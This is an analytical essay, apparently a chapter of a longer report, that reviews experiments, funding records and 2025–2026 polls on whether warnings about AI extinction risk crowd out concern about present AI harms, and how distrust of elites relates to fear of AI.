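In late June 2023, about four weeks after the statement on extinction, *Nature* published an editorial, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In passages that Price quotes, the editors compared such talk to a magician's sleight of hand and wrote that the image of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the editorial's further complaints that such talk feeds a race between nations and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

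The claim had appeared before the editorial put it in a well-known publication. On 15 May, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, had responded to Hinton's warnings by urging people to concentrate on today's problems. Some of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a 2022 study, already feared that stories about superintelligence distract from pressing issues. One said that such stories are easy to tell, but that this doesn't mean they describe the greatest risk.

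Price replied that people can care about both kinds of risk, and that limited time and money are a reason to plan for them together. In August 2023, Brauner and Chan argued in the TIME article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that fixing AI's current problems could help prevent the extreme ones. Both replies are sensible, but they are about what people could do, and the editors had made a claim about what was happening.

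### Three experiments on 10,800 people

The best test of the claim about individual concern comes from Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they report three online experiments, run between February and June 2024, with no participant in more than one. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain, and the third had 4,800 in the United States.

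Hoes and Gilardi assigned people at random to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts on a single topic: AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms or its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The headlines came from real articles, which the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite in the style of the New York Times so that only the topic would differ between groups.

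Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be if they happened. The table gives the average change in these ratings among people who read the extinction headlines, compared with people who read nothing.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
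| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values upward because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if all 69 were false, three or four would be expected to pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance.

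The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by about 7 percent of the scale's range, though the effect on a 10-point version of the question in the third experiment was too uncertain to rely on. Most of the changes in concern about present harms were upward, but only one was clearly more than chance. People who read about extinction still rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe, as every other group did.

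The drop of 0.42 in the second experiment is the only result that favors the displacement claim, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the drop were real, reading about extinction would have made people think present harms were less important but just as likely, as *Nature*'s editors feared. Hoes and Gilardi looked for the effect again a few weeks later with more people and didn't find it. The p-value they report implies that the true effect in the third experiment was probably between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4 on the 10-point scale. A small amount of displacement is consistent with that range, but a drop as large as the one in the second experiment is not.

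### How far the experiments reach

Participants read only five headlines, whereas people in 2026 have had more than three years of warnings, and repeated exposure could have effects that a few minutes of reading can't. Participants could also rate every risk highly, so the ratings are a poor guide to what someone would give up if they had to choose. Hoes states the result more cautiously than the paper's title does. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

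People's attitudes also don't reliably predict what they do. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) had 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political speech about AI and jobs, or no speech. The balanced speech raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 4 percentage points, but people who read a balanced or optimistic speech were about 3 points less willing to sign a petition. Almost 43 percent of all participants said they intended to sign one, and about 3 percent did. A warning could therefore reduce what people do about present harms without reducing their concern, or the reverse.

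The largest gap in the experiments is that they did not include editors, foundations or legislatures. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people talk about AI, accepts that the Zurich result is evidence against displacement in individual minds but leaves open whether funding, expertise and regulators' attention are displaced. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who had once made the distraction argument, also distinguished individual opinions from the coalitions that influence policy, and said he had been wrong about both. In his view, people worried about catastrophe and people worried about bias had often helped each other's causes since 2023, though they were mostly unwilling to work together.

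### Attention and money after the spring of 2023

Later in 2023, Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance, searched the public record for signs that worry about extinction was crowding out concern about present harms. Interest in extinction risk had jumped that spring, so if it had this effect, the people and groups working on present harms should have lost attention or support. He disclosed that he sympathized more with those worried about extinction.

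Grunewald found that Google searches for most of the advocates and organizations he checked held steady or rose. He also estimated how searches about existential risk moved with searches for other topics, controlling for general interest in AI. A rise of one standard deviation in existential risk searches went with a fall of 0.3 in searches for "copyright" and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. He called this weak evidence, because factors missing from his model could have moved both kinds of search, and "copyright" covers many subjects besides AI.

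Funding is easier to interpret. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, following a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. It also gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years, following a grant of $1 million over three years. That November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. Foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so some of these decisions may reflect priorities from before the warnings spread. A few grants also can't show what other funders did.

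The evidence on lawmakers' time was more mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks. At Britain's AI safety summit a few days later, three of the four roundtables about risks were on subjects closely related to human extinction. Grunewald counted that as some evidence of crowding out, though the organizers of an international meeting have good reason to pick dangers that cross borders.

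Since then, present harms have if anything drawn more interest. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when news spread of suicides linked to chatbots. This supports the case against displacement, because a subject that few people look up can't take much attention from anything else. But it also makes Grunewald's search data less informative than they seem, because the surge whose effect they measure was small.

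In California, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, on catastrophic risks, in September 2025 and a law on companion chatbots two weeks later. In Europe, lawmakers have delayed and slimmed down key parts of the AI Act, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder. Supporters of the delay argued mostly from cost and competitiveness, and could have made the same arguments if nobody had mentioned extinction, though Kayser-Bril would see displacement in what happened.

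Nobody has measured well whether news coverage of one AI danger crowds out coverage of another. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, notes that large-scale research on public discussion of AI is scarce. One of the few long-term studies it cites, an analysis of 30 years of New York Times coverage, found that fear of losing control of AI grew alongside hope for uses such as health care.

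Experts' worries don't seem to be concentrated on one danger either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to pick from 24 risks the three that worried them most for the years to 2030. If they had picked at random, each risk would have been chosen by about 12.5 percent of them. Weapons and cyberattacks came top with 26.8 percent, compared with 23.5 percent for power centralization, 22.1 for disinformation and 21.6 for dangerous capabilities.

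### The argument, premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues found that critics mostly made the distraction argument in interviews and opinion pieces, so they wrote it out in full. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. In their reconstruction, it goes like this:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment in AI; it lets technology executives dominate policy debate while they call for self-regulation; it lets companies frame the debate around the future; and it leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
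2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. For each effect in the first premise, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it happened, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion in 2023. They say there is no evidence that fear of extinction caused this, and that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the funding and the fear. They are probably right about most of the funding, but Landau-Taylor's history of how people who worried about superintelligence came to fund and found AI companies is some evidence that fear contributed, even if nobody can say how much.

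Executives are also prominent in the debate, probably because of their money and position. They dominate policy in many industries, usually by playing risks down, and many academics and campaigners signed the extinction statement alongside them.

Swoboda and colleagues found little sign that companies steer every discussion toward the future. They note that Google's chief executive publicly called biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable" in February 2024 and took the feature offline. This is a weak example, because a company can apologize for a bad product and still tell lawmakers to focus on something else.

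People who deny that worry about catastrophe crowds out concern for present harms cite California Governor Gavin Newsom, who in 2024 signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic risks from AI. His example refutes the idea that politicians had stopped dealing with present harms, but it can't show that they did as much about those harms as they would have without the year of argument over SB 1047.

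The first premise is therefore poorly supported. Some of the four effects are real, but hardly anyone has shown that talk of extinction caused them. The second premise is weaker still, because it relies on the assumption that attention to AI is fixed. More investment could pay for work on both bias and runaway systems, and a law that requires testing can serve both purposes. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real. Someone worried about bias might want a laboratory to focus on cleaning training data, which might do nothing to stop a superintelligence.

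The paper concludes that the argument is "largely unsupported", which is fair but doesn't show that the argument is false. The paper relies largely on Grunewald for the claim that attention isn't zero-sum, so it and his paper are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

### Why worries about AI tend to go together

A rival to the displacement theory is that worries about AI usually reinforce each other. Someone who learns that a chatbot encouraged a suicide may trust AI companies less, and then find it easier to believe that they could lose control of a more dangerous system.

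Travis M., in *Study Report*, asked 403 Americans in October 2025 how much they worried about 16 things, including scams, lost jobs, concentration of power and superintelligence. People who worried more about any one of these tended to worry more about each of the others. The average correlation between two worries was 0.48, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. People differed more in how much they worried about AI overall than in which dangers worried them most.

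That makes it unlikely that the public is split between people who fear executives and people who fear machines. But a correlation across people doesn't show that raising one worry raises another. Anxious people may worry about everything, and some people give high ratings on any survey. A correlation of 0.48 also means that one worry accounts for only about 23 percent of the variation in another (0.48 squared), so many people could fear one danger but not another. The better evidence that one worry reinforces another is the first Zurich experiment, where reading about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms. The effect was smaller and less certain in the third experiment.

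Campaigners already act on the theory. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 that heard a case for safety rules. The script began with jobs, data centers and harm to children, then covered people using AI to cause catastrophe or control others, and AI acting alone. It ended with the rules the government should adopt. In the second round, the researchers added the story of the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants had not heard, and found that warnings of catastrophe stopped sounding like fearmongering to them. Liberals and conservatives both accepted the combined message. No group heard only part of the script, so the tests can't show whether the early worries helped the later ones or just came before them.

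Combining messages can still have a downside, because a campaign has limited time on the air. Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans messages on six themes and repeatedly asked them to pick the ones most and least likely to make them act. Jobs and children did best, and existential risk came last. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports a similar result from a trial that Social Change Lab, a British research group, ran in March 2026 with 3,467 adults. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58 and extinction 14. A charity that spent its whole budget on extinction would probably get fewer signatures than one that talked about data centers. That would hurt the charity, but it isn't evidence that hearing about extinction makes anyone care less about data centers.

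Two worries can go together even when their remedies conflict. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes a trade-off between the risk of losing control of AI and the risk of tyranny, because a would-be dictator needs an obedient AI. It argues that the size of the trade-off depends on the circumstances and needs empirical research. Someone who fears both outcomes equally may still have to decide which one to spend money on preventing.

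### Do stories about elites crowd out fear of the machine?

Almost all of this research is about whether fear of catastrophe reduces concern about present harms. The reverse could also happen. People who repeatedly hear that the real danger is greedy executives or power-hungry officials may come to see AI as only a tool, and stop worrying about AI that nobody controls.

One worry can also crowd out another for political reasons. Commerce Secretary Lutnick complained that national security had been used as a cover for censorship, which suggests that some conservatives link AI safety with policing speech. For them, concern about bias and misinformation may have discredited other people's warnings about runaway systems.

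No published experiment seems to have tested whether stories about elites lower concern about loss of control. The Zurich experiments come close. One group read headlines about immediate harms such as biased software and misinformation, and everyone rated existential risks. The data are public, so someone could check whether those headlines lowered concern about catastrophe, but the headlines were not about elites abusing power. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on themes that included inequality, the closest of them to elite abuse, but they compared how persuasive the messages were and did not measure whether a message about one danger changed concern about another. Social Change Lab planned to include surveillance among the harms it compared, according to Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, but the outcomes it planned to measure were people's intentions and actions.

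A direct test would assign people at random to read a story about elites abusing AI, a story about AI escaping control, both or neither, and would then measure both concerns. All four groups are necessary, as some invented results show. These are average levels of concern about loss of control, from 1 to 10:

| | No rogue-AI story | Rogue-AI story |
|---|---|---|
| No elite-abuse story | 5.0 | 6.0 |
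| Elite-abuse story | 4.8 | 5.4 |

Here the elite story lowers concern by 0.2 when people read it alone and by 0.6 when they also read about rogue AI. It therefore removes 0.4 of the 1.0 points that the rogue AI story adds on its own. People who read both stories are still more worried than people who read neither, so a researcher who compared only those two groups would wrongly conclude that the stories reinforce each other. If they did, the bottom row might be 5.3 and 6.5.

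The same table for concern about elites would show whether rogue-AI stories crowd that out, so one experiment could test both directions.

If answers vary with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, a study needs about 1,100 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 0.3-point difference between two groups. Detecting that one story reduces another's effect by 0.3 points takes about 2,200 people in each of four groups, or roughly 8,700 in all, because the calculation combines the noise of four averages instead of two. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more people than that over their three experiments. The researchers should also decide beforehand how small an effect would be too small to matter, since a study that finds no effect may only have been too weak to detect one.

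The stories would have to match in everything but their subject. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports a study of 1,794 people in which stories about an individual victim raised concern more than stories about statistics, apparently because they were more vivid. If the executive in one story ruins a named woman and the rogue AI in the other damages "critical infrastructure", the experiment would mostly measure the effect of vividness. Every participant should read two pieces of the same length in random order, with a neutral article about AI in place of any missing story. Neither story should propose a remedy, because people who dislike a remedy may play down the problem it addresses, an effect called solution aversion.

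The survey questions also need careful wording, because someone who agrees that "AI could get out of control" may be thinking of a reckless company. Survey items in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) avoid this by defining "AI system" as the behavior of the system alone, not the intentions of its developers or operators. A matching set of items could ask about people who use AI that works exactly as they intend.

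A useful addition would be a fifth group that reads the tool claim itself, in which executives invent the danger for profit. A story about executives abusing powerful AI could easily make people more afraid of AI, because it implies that AI is powerful. The tool claim could have the opposite effect because it directly contradicts the warning, yet suspicious commentators often tell both stories at once.

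Finally, researchers could give each participant a few dollars to keep or to divide between a group that campaigns against concentrated power and one that studies loss of control. If participants couldn't keep the money, every dollar they gave to one group would be a dollar less for the other, so the design itself would produce displacement.

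## What distrust of elites does to concern about AI

In the autumn of 2026, about three-quarters of Americans distrusted the leaders of AI companies, and about three-quarters worried that AI might threaten human survival. Distrust clearly hasn't made most people less afraid. It may have done so for some, because it is easy to dismiss a warning from someone you don't trust, and polls that measure trust and fear separately can hide this effect.

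### The polls of autumn 2026

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of American adults published on 30 September, has the fullest set of questions. In it, 73 percent of respondents were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38 percent very concerned and 35 percent somewhat). Asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. Only 24 percent had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 29 percent had "not so much" and 45 percent had none. Eighty-six percent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9 percent did not.

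Politico's poll came earlier. Public First, a London polling firm and not the American campaign network of the same name, questioned 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September, the three days after Amodei called for a slowdown. According to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 percent thought it almost certain that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent moderate, a total of 63 percent. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reports that another 22 percent saw a very small risk or none.

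Other polls that autumn had similar results. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the speed was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). In a September poll for CNN, three-quarters felt more fearful than hopeful about AI's rapid growth, according to The Yeshiva World's *AI ANXIETY* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and wanted companies to slow development but not stop it.

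How much fear a poll finds depends a lot on the question. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent can be "somewhat concerned" about it, but far fewer people say extinction is likely. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters polled between 29 May and 3 June said it was likely. That was before the summer's break-ins, so wording may not explain the whole difference from the September polls.

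General unease about AI began before the warnings of 2026. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, and was 52 percent again in June 2026. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reported a new high in anxiety that September. But in Quinnipiac's poll later that month, 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their own daily lives, little changed since March.

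### Many people hold both worries

More Americans picked human misuse of AI than AI itself as the greater worry, by 52 to 33, but the question doesn't measure how much more it worries them. Someone who rates misuse at 9 out of 10 and rogue agents at 8 gives the same answer as someone who rates them at 9 and 1. The split therefore doesn't support the conclusion by Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac University, that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself.

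The two worries overlap a good deal. At least 25 percent of adults were concerned about human survival and also chose misuse by people as the bigger worry, because 73 percent were concerned about survival and only 48 percent did not choose misuse. The figure could be as high as 52 percent, if everyone who chose misuse was also concerned about survival. If the answers to the two questions were unrelated, it would be about 38 percent.

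Some of these people may have only one worry, because someone who expects terrorists to use AI to create a plague could say yes to both questions. "People using AI to harm humanity" also covers scammers and foreign armies as well as executives and officials, so the 52 percent are not all worried about elites.

The split is also no evidence that one worry displaced the other, because when people must choose one answer, any gain for one is a loss for another. Suppose a person's worry about agents rises from 4 to 7 over a year, while their worry about misuse rises from 3 to 8. The person switches from choosing agents to choosing misuse, and a pollster would record a fall in the share who worry more about agents, even though this person worries about agents much more than before. To test for displacement, researchers would have to measure each worry separately and check whether one fell because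 the other rose. Hoes and Gilardi did this for extinction and present harms, but not for abuses by elites.

If 74 percent of adults distrust the leaders of AI companies and 73 percent are concerned about survival, at least 47 percent hold both views. So at least 64 percent of the people who distrust the leaders worry about survival, and distrust evidently doesn't prevent the worry in most of them. But we can't tell from the totals whether distrust weakens the worry; for that we would need a table of concern by level of trust. The totals allow for everyone who trusts the leaders to be concerned, in which case distrust goes with less concern, or for all the concerned people to be distrustful, in which case it goes with more.

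CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) compares distrust with worry about AI, but only distrust of the government and worry about jobs. Two-thirds of the 2,064 adults YouGov surveyed for CBS from 13 to 15 May thought government policy would not ensure that AI is used appropriately. They were especially likely to believe that AI would reduce the number of American jobs. This is the opposite of what we would expect if distrust displaced concern about AI, but Democrats are more likely than Republicans to hold both views, so party may explain much of the connection.

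### Sincere warnings from people the public distrusts

Politico's pollsters asked directly about the tool claim. About half of Americans said that AI leaders who warn the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, while 26 percent said the warnings are marketing meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important. Landymore calls the skeptics "a loud minority", which is fair, although a quarter of the country is a large minority. Respondents also had to choose between sincerity and marketing, even if they thought Amodei was sincere and stood to gain.

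The poll limits how far the tool claim can have reduced fear. If none of the 26 percent who called the warnings marketing saw even a moderate risk to humanity, then the 63 percent who did see one all came from the other 74 percent of the public and made up 85 percent of that group. If the skeptics had been just as worried, the national figure would have been 85 percent instead of 63. Belief in the tool claim could therefore have lowered public concern by at most 22 points, unless it also weakened the fears of people who don't fully accept it.

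The real effect is probably much smaller, because some of the skeptics must see a risk. Others may have been unafraid of AI before they concluded that anyone who warns about it is acting out of self-interest. Public First asked the same people both questions, so it could report how worried the skeptics were. That would be the most useful single number on this subject, but neither Landymore nor Anadolu Agency gives it.

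People can believe that an executive truly fears AI and still not want that executive in charge of it. This may be why half the public thinks the warnings are sincere while only a quarter trusts the people who give them. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) found this pattern with Musk in May. It quoted his statement that AI is "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization" and asked whether people trusted him to manage the risks. A majority did not, though many took the warning seriously. Several pointed out, unprompted, that he was building the technology he warned about.

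Distrust also affects how people respond to reassurances. Blue Rose Research (2026), an American polling firm that works with Democrats, asked voters how much they trusted leaders in government and the technology industry who say AI's economic gains will benefit everyone. It reported that voters "are suspicious of leaders who say everything is OK". Someone who discounts everything elites say will discount Huang's optimism as well as Amodei's alarm, and could end up about as worried as before.

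More people suspect the companies' aims than believe the tool claim. In the May poll, CBS News (2026) asked whether AI companies and developers were encouraging the use of AI for each of four purposes. Seventy-eight percent said yes to "give themselves more power", and the same share said yes to replacing human workers. But 71 percent said the companies also wanted scientific and medical advances, so at least 49 percent of adults thought they wanted both advances and power. Suspecting companies of using AI to gain power is different from suspecting them of inventing its dangers.

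### Trust in companies and support for slowing AI

The most detailed study of how trust relates to fear of AI is *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025). It analyzes the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which questioned 1,099 American adults between May and July 2023. Respondents rated their agreement with statements such as "AI is likely to cause human extinction" from 1 to 7. They also said how much they trusted governments, AI companies and AI itself, and whether they supported slowing AI development or banning its most advanced forms.

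People who trusted AI companies less tended to see more risk in AI and were more likely to support slowing its development. Trust correlated at −0.39 with perceived risk and at −0.41 with support for slowing development.

Distrust of government had a different effect. Bullock and colleagues estimated how each kind of trust affected support for restraint, holding constant the other kinds and background facts such as age, income and politics. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much support changed when trust rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread around the average.

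| Trust in | Support for slowing AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| Government | +0.23 | +0.20 |
| AI companies | −0.27 | −0.11 |
| AI technology | −0.37 | −0.39 |

If someone's trust in AI companies and trust in government are both one standard deviation below average, their distrust of companies raises their support for slowing AI by 0.27 and their distrust of government lowers it by 0.23, so the two almost cancel out. Such people are common because trust in government and trust in AI companies tend to go together. Whether distrust of elites raises or lowers support for slowing AI therefore depends on which elites people distrust. If the same person's trust in AI technology is also one standard deviation below average, their support for slowing it is 0.41 higher than average, or about two-thirds of a point on the 7-point scale.

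When Bullock and colleagues controlled for fear of AI, the effect of trust in companies on support for slowing AI shrank by about half, from −0.27 to −0.14. This could be because distrusting companies makes people more afraid of AI, which makes them want to restrain it, or because people who already fear AI stop trusting the companies that build it. A survey taken at one time can't show which explanation is right.

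Part of the correlation also comes from how the survey measured trust in companies. One of its three questions was whether AI's creators "can control all current and future versions of the AI". Anyone who fears loss of control will say no, even if they think the creators are honest and well-meaning. So the correlation between fear and distrust of motives is probably weaker than −0.39.

Distrust and worry also moved together in more recent polls by Gallup and Bentley University, as they did in the AIMS data. The share of Americans who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 21 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, while the share who thought AI does more harm than good fell from 40 percent to 31 percent. By 2026, trust had fallen to 27 percent and the share who saw more harm had risen to nearly 40 percent, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. But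 three readings are few, and news about AI could have driven both trends.

### When people dislike the remedy

Distrust of government could lower fear of AI through solution aversion. Someone who dreads the world state that Thiel describes, or who dislikes new systems of rules as Lind does, would have a motive to think AI is safe.

The psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay named this effect in *Solution Aversion* (2014). In their best-known experiment, Americans read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the twenty-first century, and then about a policy to address the warming. When the policy was a carbon tax or some other regulation, 22 percent of Republicans believed that temperatures would rise at least that much. When the policy relied on the free market, such as through green technology, 55 percent did. Democrats' answers did not differ between the two policies.

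Campbell and Kay found a similar pattern with air pollution. They also found it among liberals. People who favored gun control thought violent break-ins were less of a problem when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws. These results are evidence that the effect isn't limited to conservatives or to the climate.

These experiments were small, with between 120 and 188 participants each. If about 30 Republicans read each version of the climate policy, the true difference between the versions could be anywhere from 10 to 56 points. Dan Kahan and colleagues found a related result in a larger experiment, published in 2015, on about 3,000 people in the United States and England. Some participants first read about geoengineering, which means using technology to cool the planet or remove carbon from the air, and others read a call for tighter limits on emissions. Those who read about geoengineering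 were less divided by political outlook when they then judged a study of climate change. That supports the general idea, but a large repeat of Campbell and Kay's own design would be better evidence of how strong the effect is.

Solution aversion probably matters less for AI at present, because most people like the remedies. It can only affect people who dislike the remedies they expect. In Quinnipiac's poll, 9 percent opposed independent safety standards and 25 percent were unconcerned about human survival. Even if every opponent was unconcerned, at least 16 percent of adults were unconcerned for some other reason. Those people might still dislike a harsher remedy than the one in the question. Politico found that 31 percent wanted companies to keep developing more advanced AI when the alternative was a pause.

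The Engagious focus groups come closer to testing this. Participants backed six specific measures, including mandatory incident reports and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Because conservatives mistrusted bureaucracy, they were more willing to accept such measures than "more regulation" in general. Some liberals also doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" If people can support the rules without believing that AI could cause a catastrophe, they have less reason to deny that risk to avoid regulation.

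In the first round of groups, the researchers' script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, the researchers replaced the three men with the Hugging Face story, which persuaded many more people. Conservatives may have discounted the first warning because of who gave it. But a story about a real attack is also better evidence than an executive's opinion, and the researchers changed other parts of the script at the same time, so it isn't clear how much distrust contributed to the difference.

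Researchers could easily adapt Campbell and Kay's design to AI. They could describe the same danger to everyone, then tell one group that the remedy is an international licensing body, tell another that it is making companies pay for harm they cause, and tell a third nothing about remedies. If solution aversion applies, people who distrust international bodies should rate the danger lower in the first group than in the other two. Researchers do not seem to have run this experiment.

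### How the parties differ

If distrust of government lowered fear of AI, we would expect Republicans to be less worried, since their party has traditionally been more opposed to regulation. They are, but the details don't fit that explanation well. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll of 18–21 September for the Economist, and Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) compares answers from August 2026 with answers from late 2024. In the table, the Politico figures compare 2024 Harris voters with 2024 Trump voters.

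| Poll in 2026 | View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News, May | Government policy will not ensure appropriate use of AI | 80% | 47% |
| AP-NORC, October | AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% |
| YouGov, September | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% |
| Politico, September | AI development should pause | 58% | 44% |
| Politico, September | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 70% | 60% |
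| CBS News, May | AI companies want more power for themselves | 83% | 75% |
| Rutgers University, August | AI needs strict regulation | 62% | 57% |

The parties differ most about whether the current government will handle AI properly and least about whether AI needs strict regulation. Republicans were much less likely than Democrats to call the risks very serious, yet almost as likely to want strict rules. This doesn't fit solution aversion, under which people who doubt the danger should also dislike the rules. Most Republicans also suspect AI companies of seeking power, so there is little sign that distrust of companies is a left-wing attitude.

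Loyalty to the president is a simpler explanation for the difference in worry. In late 2024, 56 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026 the parties had swapped places, at 44 and 56 percent, while overall confidence had barely moved. People's basic views of government and business seldom change that fast, but in January 2025 Biden had been replaced by Trump, who was promoting AI enthusiastically. If Democrats win back the White House, the two parties might swap places again.

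Trump's influence over his own voters has limits, however. He called talk of runaway AI a hoax on 14 September, while Politico's poll was under way, but 60 percent of his voters still saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The 17 percent who thought this outcome almost certain were evenly divided between his voters and Harris's. AP-NORC's poll also found that people under 30 were more worried about the speed of AI development than people over 60, Fortune reported.

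### Conspiracy belief and populist attitudes

There are no good data on how conspiracy belief affects fear of AI. The autumn polls sort people by party, age and past vote, but none seems to have measured whether people see secret plots behind events or hold the populist view that a corrupt elite has betrayed ordinary people. Research on other dangers suggests that both attitudes could raise or lower concern about AI, depending on what the distrusted elites say about it.

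In 2018 Matthew Hornsey and colleagues published studies, each covering more than 20 countries, of how conspiracy belief relates to views on vaccines and climate change. People who believed in conspiracies were more likely to think vaccines dangerous. In the United States they were also more likely to doubt climate change, though this link was weaker and less consistent elsewhere. The political scientist Robert Huber found in 2020 that Britons with stronger populist attitudes were more skeptical about climate change. Officials and scientists say that vaccines are safe and that climate change is dangerous, and people who distrust them tend to believe the opposite in both cases.

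Elites disagree about AI, so someone who thinks powerful people lie could decide either that Amodei invented the danger to sell shares or that Trump and Huang are hiding it to protect an industry. The New American and The Dossier, which suspect a plan for global control, have taken the first view. But the second may be just as common, since companies and governments have a longer record of hiding the dangers of products than of exaggerating them. Surveying people about both suspicions and their fear of AI could show which suspicion prevails.

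### Outside the United States

Much less is known about other countries. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that 42 percent thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33 percent thought they did. That suggests much less distrust than the 74 percent in Quinnipiac's poll, but the surveys are more than a year apart and the questions differ, since many people could distrust a company's leaders without thinking that its developers ignore safety.

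Seismic also found that poorer people in the five countries were more worried about AI's harms. Trippenbach and colleagues connect this to other research showing that poorer people trust institutions less and feel more aggrieved, and they think people see AI as part of a system that already works against them. If so, distrust of elites would be one source of fear of AI rather than an alternative to it. But the two findings come from separate surveys, and poorer people also have a more direct reason to worry, because losing a job would hurt them more.

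Bullock and colleagues report that a 2024 study in Singapore by Pande and Taeihagh linked people's acceptance of autonomous AI systems to how risky they thought the systems were and how much they trusted the government to regulate. Trust in government may therefore have different effects in different places. It was associated with support for slowing AI in the AIMS data and with willingness to accept it in Singapore. Both results make sense if people who trust a regulator want it to act and then feel safe once it has.

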